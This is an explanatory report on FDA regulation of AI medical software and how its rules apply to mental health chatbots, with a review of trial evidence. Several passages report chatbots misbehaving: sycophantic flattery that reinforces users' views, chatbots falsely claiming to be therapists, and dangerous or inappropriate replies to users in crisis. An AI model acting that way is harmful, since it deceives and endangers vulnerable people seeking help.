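# How the FDA proposes to regulate AI in medical products, and what its rules leave uncovered for mental health chatbots

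## What are therapy chatbots, and how does the FDA regulate medical software?

A therapy chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language and that its maker offers as mental health treatment or support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell such software as a medical treatment, under the same law that covers pacemakers and surgical instruments. As of November 2026, the FDA had authorized no chatbot for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing released on 20 November by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Many people still use chatbots for this purpose. Since late 2024, the FDA has been collecting advice on how to test and monitor medical products that run on the kind of AI behind these chatbots.

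### The products and their users

Some therapy chatbots teach users about mental health or lead them through breathing exercises, while others offer support between visits to a therapist. Some people also discuss their troubles with general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which answer questions on any topic. Companion chatbots, another related type, play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In older mental health apps, the maker often writes every message in advance, and the program chooses among them based on the user's taps or keywords. The conversation can be stilted, but a clinician can read every possible message before the app goes on sale.

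Newer chatbots have no such script. They run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. The model takes in the conversation so far, along with instructions from the maker that the user does not normally see, and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same message can get different replies. The basic procedure does not check the reply against the facts or the user's medical history.

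Developers then adjust the model further, typically by rewarding the kind of reply that people rate highly. The finished product has a known tendency to flatter users and reinforce what they already think, which is called sycophancy. This is a serious flaw in mental health care, since a therapist must sometimes contradict a patient. GAO warns that there is no universal way to turn sycophancy off. Companies have to adjust their hidden instructions and reward signals, and users have to change their own settings. Makers of therapy chatbots say they train their products on mental health data and therapeutic techniques, but GAO notes that these products too can give confident replies that are wrong or that miss the user's circumstances.

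Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO. That figure is consistent with a nationally representative survey of the same age group from November 2025, which McBain, Cantor and colleagues describe in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). An earlier survey by researchers at RAND, Brown and Harvard found that about one in eight adolescents and young adults did so, with use most common from ages 18 to 21, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025). Use has probably grown, though differences between the two surveys could account for part of the gap.

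Estimates for adults range more widely. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* gives 22 percent. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI, told the FDA that 24 percent of a representative sample of 2,000 adults had used language models for mental health. In testimony to a House committee, Wei (2025) cited surveys with figures from about 25 to 50 percent of people. The top of that range is hard to believe for the whole population, since only around half of American adults use chatbots at all, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). A fifth to a quarter of adults is a safer estimate. That estimate shows little about how heavily people use chatbots, because "advice" can mean a single question about sleep or months of nightly conversation. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional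 Research Service, writes that much of what is known about how people interact with chatbots comes from short-term studies or the companies' own disclosures.

Much of the use of chatbots for mental health support involves products not designed as therapy. Data & Society, a research institute that studies everyday chatbot use, reports in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that language models regularly function as mental health tools. This complicates FDA regulation because the agency's authority depends mainly on what a maker intends its product to do.

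### Device classes and routes to market

US law treats software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, unless a statute excludes it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a background paper the FDA prepared for its outside advisers, cites estimates of tens of thousands of mental health apps and notes that most of those on the market are consumer wellness products that the agency neither reviews nor authorizes. For some low-risk products that do count as devices, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce the device rules. One such product is an app that gives psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises.

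The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Unless a regulation exempts a device, its maker must meet general controls: register with the agency, list the device, run a quality system, and report adverse events, corrections and removals. Most Class I devices, which carry the lowest risk, need only these controls, and makers can sell them without prior review. For Class II devices, which carry moderate risk, the FDA can add special controls. It writes these separately for each type of device, and they may require clinical data, software testing or particular warnings on the label. Class III devices carry the highest risk.

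Three routes lead to authorization, the FDA's permission to sell:

- **510(k) clearance** is for devices of low to moderate risk that resemble something already legally on the market. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to that earlier device, known as the predicate, meaning that it is as safe and effective.
- **De Novo classification** is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. A successful request creates a new device type, and later products can then use the first one as their predicate.
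- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices. The maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, without relying on a comparison.

Strictly, only the last of these makes a device "FDA approved", though companies and journalists often use the phrase for all three.

The first therapy chatbot may well have to take the De Novo route. The FDA told its advisers that a new type of moderate-risk device with a specific diagnostic or therapeutic benefit, and no predicate, would likely need special controls. Unless a maker can persuade the agency that its chatbot is equivalent to one of the existing products, which do not use AI, the first successful application would therefore set the conditions that later therapy chatbots of the same type have to meet. EndeavorRx, a digital treatment for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), is a precedent. Its De Novo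 authorization in June 2020 created a classification that some later products have used, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026).

Authorization also determines who can obtain a device. Most digital mental health devices authorized so far require a prescription, because the FDA considers them unsafe without the supervision of a licensed practitioner. To sell a product over the counter, its maker must show that people can use it safely and effectively on their own. The FDA may then ask for extra controls, such as human factors testing, in which the maker studies how people use the product and where they make mistakes. Moving a cleared device from prescription to over-the-counter sale would probably require a new submission. Prescription requirements matter for therapy chatbots because much of their appeal is that anyone can open one at night without an appointment.

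### What the FDA has authorized

In November 2025 the FDA said it had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health uses. It had also authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices that do not use AI, for conditions including insomnia, depression, anxiety disorders, substance use disorders and ADHD.

Both totals have since changed. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices reached 1,614 in September 2026, and none of them uses generative AI (the kind that composes new text or images) or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Moen, who writes for a company that has its own mental health app, gives the same total. The FDA has also cleared at least one more non-AI product, Motivista (30 July 2026), which treats the negative symptoms of schizophrenia,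 such as loss of motivation, alongside outpatient care from a clinician. By Moen's count, it was the fourth psychiatric digital treatment cleared since 2024, and all four used the 510(k) route. The non-AI total is therefore probably still close to twenty, though the FDA has not published a new figure.

The claim that no AI device has authorization for mental health needs some care, because the FDA's own papers seem to contradict it. The 2025 background paper counts autism among mental illnesses. It also names autism diagnosis aids, which give clinicians a statistical estimate of whether a child may have the condition, among the digital mental health devices already authorized. And the AI list contains six such aids, as Moen (2026) points out in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*

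The most likely explanation is loose drafting. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device center, made a narrower claim when she opened the advisers' meeting. According to the FDA's minutes, she said that none of the devices "yet involve generative AI for mental-health conditions". Her version is compatible with the list, because an autism aid analyzes patient data and returns an estimate rather than holding a conversation. The FDA's regulations file autism aids under neurological devices, but this doesn't exclude them from mental health, since the same part of the regulations includes computerized behavioral therapy, which is plainly psychiatric. Tarver's wording is more reliable, but under either wording, the FDA has authorized no therapy chatbots.

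Two companies have advertised that their therapy chatbots hold an FDA designation that allows faster review for narrow medical uses. GAO stresses that the designation does not guarantee authorization, though the advertising could give a different impression.

### The FDA's documents and their legal force

The FDA has published nothing on generative AI devices that binds a manufacturer. Binding requirements come from statutes and regulations, including the regulations that set special controls for a device type. Guidance is the agency's advice on how to meet those requirements. A company may take a different approach if it satisfies the law, although in practice most prefer to avoid a dispute with their reviewer. Draft guidance carries even less weight and is labeled "Not for implementation" until the FDA has considered comments and issued a final version. The agency uses discussion papers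 only to ask for views. It can also decline to follow its advisory committees' recommendations.

The FDA has already gone through this sequence once for AI-enabled devices, with a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents years later, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA accepted its first change control plans, in which a maker sets out future modifications for approval in advance, in 2020, several years before Congress authorized such plans and the agency wrote guidance on them. The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024, and the current final version dates from 18 August 2025, according to Yoo (2025). This is the only one of the FDA's recent AI device documents that is final.

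The broader document, a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, covers what a maker should submit and how it should manage the product over its life. The FDA initially made finalizing it a low priority, placing it on the fiscal 2026 B-list of documents to finish only if resources allowed, MedTech Dive reported.

The FDA was also working on generative AI during this period. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting on 20 November 2024 and discussed generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. On 30 September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use. Malek, of the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this request as covering generative products too. The committee met again on 6 November 2025, this time only on mental health. The background paper for that meeting carries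 a disclaimer that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

Covington writes that many in the industry expected draft guidance next. Instead, the FDA released a discussion paper on 18 August 2026, covering risk assessment, testing before sale, monitoring afterwards, foundation models (the large general models on which other companies build products) and AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the paper. The FDA's page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper does not change policy. The page also leaves open whether the FDA could adopt the ideas under its present powers or would need new ones from Congress. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists.

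The FDA had not finalized its January 2025 draft guidance by 1 October 2026, when it published its goals for the fiscal year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing the draft is now a top priority, along with writing a first draft on generative AI. No final version appears to have been published since, nor any successor to the August discussion paper. According to Moen, the fiscal 2026 agenda listed a separate guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments as "under construction", with no date.

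Covington warned in August that formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away. The October goals make a wait of months more plausible, but the 2025 draft has been pending for nearly two years. In the meantime, a company could apply for authorization of a therapy chatbot, and the FDA would have to judge it under existing device law, much as it did with the first change control plans.

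## When does a mental health chatbot count as a medical device?

Whether a product is legally a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to be used for. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression clearly counts, but it is much less certain whether one sold as help with anxiety does. The FDA has not so far applied the test to general-purpose chatbots.

### How the FDA establishes intended use

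Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines devices to include products intended to diagnose disease or "other conditions", and products intended to affect the structure or any function of the body, as long as they do not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism, as drugs do. In its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the background paper for the November meeting on mental health, the FDA includes among devices digital products that address a psychiatric condition by increasing a patient's access to professionals. The definition applies to each software function separately, so one app can have some functions that are devices and others that are not.

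A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, sets out what counts as evidence of intended use. Its current text, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) in the online Code of Federal Regulations, refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. The FDA can infer that intent from their statements, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which they distribute it. The agency may also cite as evidence a company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose the company neither labels nor advertises.

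Under the regulation, the FDA will not conclude that a firm intends a new use for its device solely because the firm knows health care providers prescribe or use it that way. This protection covers only devices that the FDA has already authorized or exempted from premarket notification, so the maker of an unauthorized chatbot could not rely on it.

When the FDA revised the regulation in 2021, some commenters argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. The agency disagreed. In *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), published in the Federal Register, it argued that a manufacturer could then escape regulation by leaving out claims or printing false ones. It quoted four dissenting Supreme Court justices in a tobacco case from 2000, who observed that the statute "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'". The majority in that case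 left the question open.

Lower courts have mostly sided with the FDA. One case involved people selling balloons of laughing gas in the parking lot of a rock concert. The court reasoned that, if the allegations were true, the sellers needed no label because buyers could tell from the setting what the gas was for. Another court treated products labeled "incense" and "not for drug use" as drugs because the vendor meant them as substitutes for cocaine. In a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, a court wrote that who actually buys a product and what they do with it help determine its intended use.

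These precedents give the FDA considerable latitude, but many involve sellers who were plainly evading the law. They sold substances with a known physical effect to people who wanted that effect. The FDA accepts that claims may matter more for a product such as honey, which has no inherent therapeutic effect. A chatbot fits neither pattern well, because conversation can change how a person feels but has no active ingredient from which to infer the maker's intent.

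### The exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software

In 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the device definition by adding section 520(o) to the Act. One exclusion covers software intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and unrelated to the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, prevention or treatment of a disease or condition. The FDA explains how it interprets this exclusion in *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2019 version.

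Under the guidance, a general wellness product must have only wellness uses and present a low risk. Its maker may claim that it promotes relaxation or helps to manage stress, but not that it "helps treat an anxiety disorder". The maker may name a chronic disease only if experts generally accept that healthy living affects the outcome. Even then, it may say only that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. For mental health, the FDA gives the example of an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise and that, "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety".

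Most of the new material in the January version concerns wearables, so it makes little difference to a chatbot that only talks. The FDA now accepts that a product can estimate blood pressure or blood glucose with a non-invasive sensor and still be a wellness product, if the maker offers the figures only for wellness and has validated any that resemble clinical values. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026), a wider range of products may now qualify, though the formal definition has not changed.

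The revision may have made matters less clear for chatbots. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns of new ambiguities that may make the guidance hard for companies to apply. One possible problem is a list of features that disqualify a product. The list covers the product's user interface and functionality as well as its advertising, and it includes references to specific diseases and prompts that recommend specific clinical action. Read literally, it contradicts the FDA's example about living well with anxiety. The list follows the passage on sensors, so the agency may have meant it only for them, but the wording doesn't say so.

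A generative chatbot will probably mention depression once the user does, and a responsible one will urge a suicidal user to contact a crisis line. Neither response should turn a wellness product into a device, and the FDA has not suggested that it would. Under the guidance, a wellness product may suggest that seeing a professional could help, as long as the message does not name a disease or recommend a treatment. However, the FDA wrote that allowance for readings outside a normal wellness range and has not explained how it would apply to a conversation.

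The low-risk requirement is also hard to apply to conversation. A product is not low risk if it is invasive, is implanted, or uses an intervention or technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. The FDA's examples are all physical, such as sunlamps, lasers, implants and electrical stimulation of the nervous system. The FDA also recommends checking whether it already regulates products of the same type, and it regulates computerized behavioral therapy. A strict reviewer could therefore decide that a chatbot delivering therapy exercises is not low risk, even if its advertising mentions only stress.

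But the exclusion Congress wrote for lifestyle software, as quoted in the guidance, contains no risk test. If a chatbot's purpose is truly unrelated to disease, it is not a device, however much harm it might do. The FDA's low-risk condition matters more for products that do not fit the exclusion but that the agency has chosen not to examine, such as some that refer to a disease. The FDA also cautions that a product is not shown to be safe or effective just because the wellness policy covers it.

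### The exclusion for software that advises clinicians

Section 520(o) also excludes software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients, known as clinical decision support software, if it meets four conditions. It cannot analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. That professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, rather than rely primarily on the software.

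The FDA reissued its guidance on this exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January, replacing a version only three weeks old. The FDA still considers that software fails the statutory test if it gives a clinician one specific answer rather than a set of options. But the agency now says it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* calls this policy the most notable change from the 2022 version. One of the FDA's examples is a program that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, which a professional then revises and finalizes. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)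 concludes that it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

The change does not cover therapy chatbots that talk directly to patients. Congress limited the exclusion to software that advises professionals, who are supposed to check the advice before they act on it. The FDA therefore states that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Most patients aren't trained to check the advice, and a person in crisis may not have time to. The FDA does not apply the exclusion to software for urgent decisions, even when clinicians use it. A language model that suggested treatment options to a psychologist and showed the evidence for them might qualify for the exclusion, but not if it sent the same suggestions to the psychologist's patient.

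The FDA's statement concerns advice about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, and the agency adds that its policies on wellness products and enforcement discretion still apply to software for patients. The statement therefore does not mean that the FDA regulates every chatbot that gives a patient advice.

### Devices that the FDA leaves alone

An FDA psychiatrist showed the advisers how these categories apply to mental health. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, set three apps side by side in order of increasing risk:

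- An app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress is not a device.
- An app that offers a "skill of the day" to patients diagnosed with anxiety is a device under enforcement discretion.
- An app that provides computerized behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders, alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician, is a device that the FDA regulates.

The tip and the skill might be the same breathing exercise, but the skill app counts as a device because its maker offers it to people with a diagnosis, to help them cope with their condition. The FDA takes the same approach to software that gives educational information, reminders or motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction. In both cases, the agency says only that it does not intend to enforce the rules "at this time", so it could start enforcing them later.

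These examples describe narrow functions. The FDA has not said whether its enforcement discretion would extend to a chatbot that offers a coping skill and then spends an hour discussing why the user is anxious.

The FDA has also made a more deliberate exception. Its new pilot program, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), exempts participating companies from needing authorization while they collect real-world data, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured treatment that works on thoughts and habits, over the phone.

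### One chatbot, four descriptions

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that can talk about the user's day, teach breathing exercises and ask the kinds of questions a cognitive behavioral therapist would ask. The company then changes how it sells the chatbot without changing the software.

If a company calls its chatbot "a companion for stressful days", the chatbot is probably not a medical device, because managing stress is on the FDA's list of wellness claims. The FDA could still argue that a chatbot built around techniques for treating anxiety disorders has a medical purpose, however it is advertised. The regulation on intended use permits that argument, but the FDA has not said how much therapeutic technique a wellness chatbot may contain.

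"Helps you manage anxiety" is the hardest of the four claims to classify, because anxiety can be a passing feeling or a psychiatric disorder. If the company means the feeling, the claim is close to managing stress, and the chatbot may count as a wellness product. If it means the disorder, the chatbot is probably a device, because the claim uses neither of the phrases the FDA accepts for products that name a disease. The FDA might still choose not to regulate the chatbot if it only reminded diagnosed patients of their coping skills. A company could reasonably ask the agency before using this wording, but choosing different wording would be more cautious.

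A chatbot marketed as one that "treats major depressive disorder" is a device, and the company needs authorization to sell it, probably through the De Novo route. A disclaimer would not change that. In a case about a product called Exachol, a court explained that the FDA can regulate an article intended as a drug even with a label stating that it isn't one, and the same regulation on intent applies to devices.

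Finally, the company could sell the software as a general-purpose assistant, which some users then treat as a therapist. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently oversee such chatbots, but the law is less settled than that suggests. The company surely knows about this common use, and under the regulation that knowledge can be evidence of intent. It is not necessarily decisive, however, and the court in the laughing gas case considered buyers' intentions relevant only if they helped to show the seller's. The maker of an assistant that people also use for coding and homework could plausibly reply that it never intended to provide therapy.

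That reply is weaker if the maker designed the chatbot for that use. The FDA's background paper cites a magazine's test of a "therapist" persona in the chatbot Grok. A company that offers such a persona would find it hard to call therapy an accidental use. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also told the FDA's advisers that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. That claim would be strong evidence of a medical purpose if it appeared on a label, but the FDA has not said whether it counts as the company's statement when a language model generates it.

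### The enforcement record

The FDA does not appear to have sent a public warning letter about a mental health chatbot. The nearest case concerns SeniorLife.AI, a mobile app that assesses users' mobility and cognitive health. After an inspection in March 2025, the FDA told the company in a letter of 21 August, *SeniorLife Technologies Inc* (2025), that the app was a device and that selling it without approval broke the law. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency considered some of the app's functions diagnostic, including predicting falls and detecting early Alzheimer's disease. *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, attributes the result largely to the company's marketing. It warns that words such as "detect", "predict" and "screen" can quickly make a product a device, whatever the company intended.

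In another 2025 letter, the FDA objected to a blood pressure feature from the wearables company Whoop, despite the company's wellness claims. The agency argued that the feature and its labeling would suggest to a user that high blood pressure might be causing her poor sleep. Mondaq's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* concludes that a product's features can establish its intended use. By January 2026, though, the FDA had softened its position. Its revised wellness guidance gives a wrist-worn device that reports blood pressure as an example of an acceptable wellness product, if the maker has validated the readings and does not imply a medical use.

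The Whoop letter is the better precedent for a chatbot sold as wellness, because in it the FDA inferred a medical purpose from what the product does. The agency later changed course, which shows how much depends on its willingness to act. Recent enforcement against device advertising has been light. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) found that two of the FDA's device offices had posted no warning letters about advertising in the period it reviewed.

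### Does the line follow the maker's words or the risk?

Critics object that a company can choose which regulator oversees its product by how it describes the product. Data & Society has recommended that the FDA adapt its frameworks to devices that work through open-ended, relational conversation. TechInformed distinguishes mental health products "used like care" from those "used like content", which carry different risks. A person who confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot marketed for stress is in the same danger as one who confides them to a chatbot marketed as a depression treatment. One concern listed in Arnall Golden Gregory's *Paranoid Android* is that any system that discusses depression or anxiety with users must reliably identify suicidal thinking.

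Ash, a chatbot from the company Slingshot, has been described in terms of both therapy and general wellness. In publicity for its launch in July 2025, Slingshot's chief executive said that Ash would take users "on a therapeutic journey" and "deliver the right modality at the right time". Slides presented to the FDA's advisers that November instead made the case for Ash in terms of general wellness, with the claim that "general wellness enforcement policies can promote innovation while preserving health". The FDA could treat the launch publicity as evidence that Ash is a therapy product, because the regulation covers everything a company says about its product. There is no public sign that it has done so.

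The case for leaving such products alone is serious. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that they offer cheap support at any hour while millions of Americans face a shortage of mental health providers. It cites a 10-week study by Ash's developers, in which 72 percent of users reported less loneliness, and a trial of another chatbot, Therabot, which reduced depressive symptoms by 51 percent. Requiring a long and expensive review for an app that teaches breathing exercises would probably do users more harm than good.

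A wellness product can reasonably offer reduced loneliness, but a large reduction in depression symptoms, as in the Therabot result, is what a treatment is supposed to achieve. A company that claims this effect is making a medical claim, which is what the device rules exist to test. The argument for leaving low-risk tools alone is therefore strongest for simple ones and weakens as a chatbot comes closer to doing a therapist's job.

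The FDA does not have to accept a maker's description of its product, so the critics are wrong about the law in one respect. The agency can also consider the product's design and known use, and its wellness policy includes a test of risk. But the critics' complaint is largely right in practice, because the FDA has not publicly used these powers against any mental health chatbot. A company that avoids mentioning disease can therefore expect to be left alone. For general-purpose chatbots, the obstacle to regulation is also partly legal, because none of the precedents described above involved a product with so many ordinary uses.

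The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 proposes a way to rank generative AI devices by risk, but the ranking applies only once a product is a device, and the paper does not settle which chatbots are. As Covington points out, the agency acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI functions now used in health care may fall outside its focus, and does not say which. Industry groups want the FDA to stay within the statute. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency not to use the word "device" for software that does not meet the legal definition.

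Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorized any generative AI devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had authorized none, but Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared a diabetes app from the company UpDoc in which patients talk to a large language model. The two accounts may differ over what counts as the device, because the language model only handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose. A therapy chatbot could not easily be divided this way, since the conversation is the treatment.

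## What is known about the benefits and harms of therapy chatbots?

Therapy chatbots seem to reduce symptoms of depression modestly over a few weeks, at least compared with no treatment. The evidence on anxiety is weaker, and few trials have followed people for more than three months. Researchers know less about harm. In tests, some chatbots respond dangerously to users in crisis, but nobody has established how often this injures anyone. Most trials tested chatbots built for mental health, some with staff ready to step in, whereas most safety tests examined general-purpose and companion chatbots that people use alone.

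### The Therabot trial

The 51 percent fall in depressive symptoms that Reason cites comes from a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers trained on dialogues between therapists and patients. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot and the rest went on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

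The 51 percent figure compares Therabot's users with their own earlier scores, but people on the waiting list improved too. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that after four weeks, average depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waiting list. The chatbot can therefore account for about 3.5 points of the improvement. This difference is still substantial and was slightly larger at eight weeks. The same caution applies to the trial's other headline figures, a 31 percent reduction in anxiety symptoms and a 19 percent reduction in concerns related to eating disorders.

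Heinz and colleagues report that 95 percent of those offered Therabot used it, sending 260 messages on average over about six hours of use. Participants rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in ordinary outpatient therapy rate their bond with their therapist.

But staff supervised Therabot during the trial, so the results are good evidence for a supervised chatbot and much weaker evidence for the same software on an app store. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times, for a total of 28 interventions among 106 users. At that rate, an app with 100,000 equally unwell users would need more than 26,000 interventions. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that generative AI can become dangerous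 to users in crisis without clinician oversight.

### Why the comparison group matters

A treatment tends to look better when it is compared with a waiting list than with a sham app. Volunteers often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would recover somewhat anyway. A waiting list accounts for that recovery, but not for the hope, daily reminders and sense of attention that come with being offered something. People on the list may be disappointed, or may put off looking for other help because they know their turn is coming. They also know which group they are in, and they report their own symptoms. A sham app, such as one that chats pleasantly without using any therapeutic technique, would give both groups hope and attention, so any remaining difference would more likely come from the therapy itself.

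Pooled results from trials with university students fit this explanation. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations compared with little or no intervention. A standard deviation measures the usual spread of scores, and researchers typically call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Chatbots showed no reliable benefit in two comparisons with another conversational program, but those comparisons were too imprecise to rule one out.

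Four trials published in 2026 used comparisons other than a waiting list alone:

| Chatbot | Participants | Compared with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 995 university students in Israel who reported distress | Group therapy; waiting list | 12 weeks, with a follow-up 3 months later |
| ChatMind | 147 English-speaking adults not in psychiatric treatment | ChatGPT; no treatment | 3 weeks |
| Limbic Care | 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression | Digital workbook | 6 weeks |
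| Rosie | 400 people from minority groups, pregnant or with a young infant | Monthly children's book club | 12 months |

Kai, an app that combines guided exercises with open conversation, had the most impressive result. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues report in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* that its users improved by about 2.2 points more on a 21-point anxiety scale than either of the other groups. Their depression scores also improved by 2 points more than those of students on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the groups.

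The raw scores make Kai's advantage less impressive. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports them, and seems to describe the same trial, with 977 students in the analysis. Anxiety among Kai's users fell by less than one point, from 7.22 to 6.31. It rose by more than one point in both other groups, so over half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. Kai may have protected its users during a stressful period, which would be a benefit. But group therapy is a weak benchmark if it leaves people more anxious. Only 64 percent of the students completed the follow-up.

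According to a news release on EurekAlert!, Kai's software flagged signs of acute distress for licensed clinicians to review, and a support team was available at all hours. The trial excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, a purpose-built product, with ChatGPT and found no advantage for ChatMind. Compared with no treatment, ChatMind reduced scores on the main depression questionnaire by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither clearly reduced anxiety or scores on a second depression questionnaire. The trial was too small to detect anything but a very large difference between the two chatbots, so ChatMind could still be somewhat better. In the ChatMind group, 39 percent of people finished all nine sessions, compared with 62 percent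 in the ChatGPT group. ChatMind relied on software to direct users in crisis to helplines, and the researchers recorded no adverse events.

The Limbic Care trial came closest to isolating the effect of conversation. Limbic, the company whose voice agent is in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, gave one group its chat app and the other a workbook with the same lessons in cognitive behavioral therapy. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) report in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* that people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it. Yet symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups. People who chose the app's guided sessions had larger reductions in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. The app ran without a clinician, using automated filters on users' messages and the model's replies.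 Adverse events did not differ between the groups, but the trial excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm. Since the team included Limbic's own researchers, the lack of extra benefit is more persuasive than a favorable result would have been.

Rosie is less relevant because it is a maternal health chatbot rather than a therapy chatbot. Gallagher reports that it made no measurable difference to anxiety or depression after a year. The participants had few symptoms at the start, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers paid chatbot users 50 cents for each question they asked. The chatbot group reported more pregnancy complications, which the researchers consider a reason for further study. The difference could be due to chance or to users becoming more aware of their symptoms.

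Smaller trials add little evidence on whether therapy chatbots help. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) divided 60 Afghan women among plain GPT-4, GPT-4 instructed to listen supportively, and a waiting list. They considered the results promising, but the groups were so small that a few unusual cases could change the outcome. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, researchers offered Wysa, an older chatbot, to London patients waiting for therapy. Depression scores changed by almost the same amount with and without it, but 30 of the 76 participants dropped out.

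The third small trial is more useful for its design. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, researchers gave 160 adults one of two versions of the chatbot Woebot for two weeks, one with generative AI and one that followed fixed rules. The trial was double-blind, which is rare in this field. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, an analysis of ten trials, describes blinding as inherently difficult because people can tell when they are talking to a chatbot. The Woebot trial avoids much of that difficulty because both groups used a chatbot.

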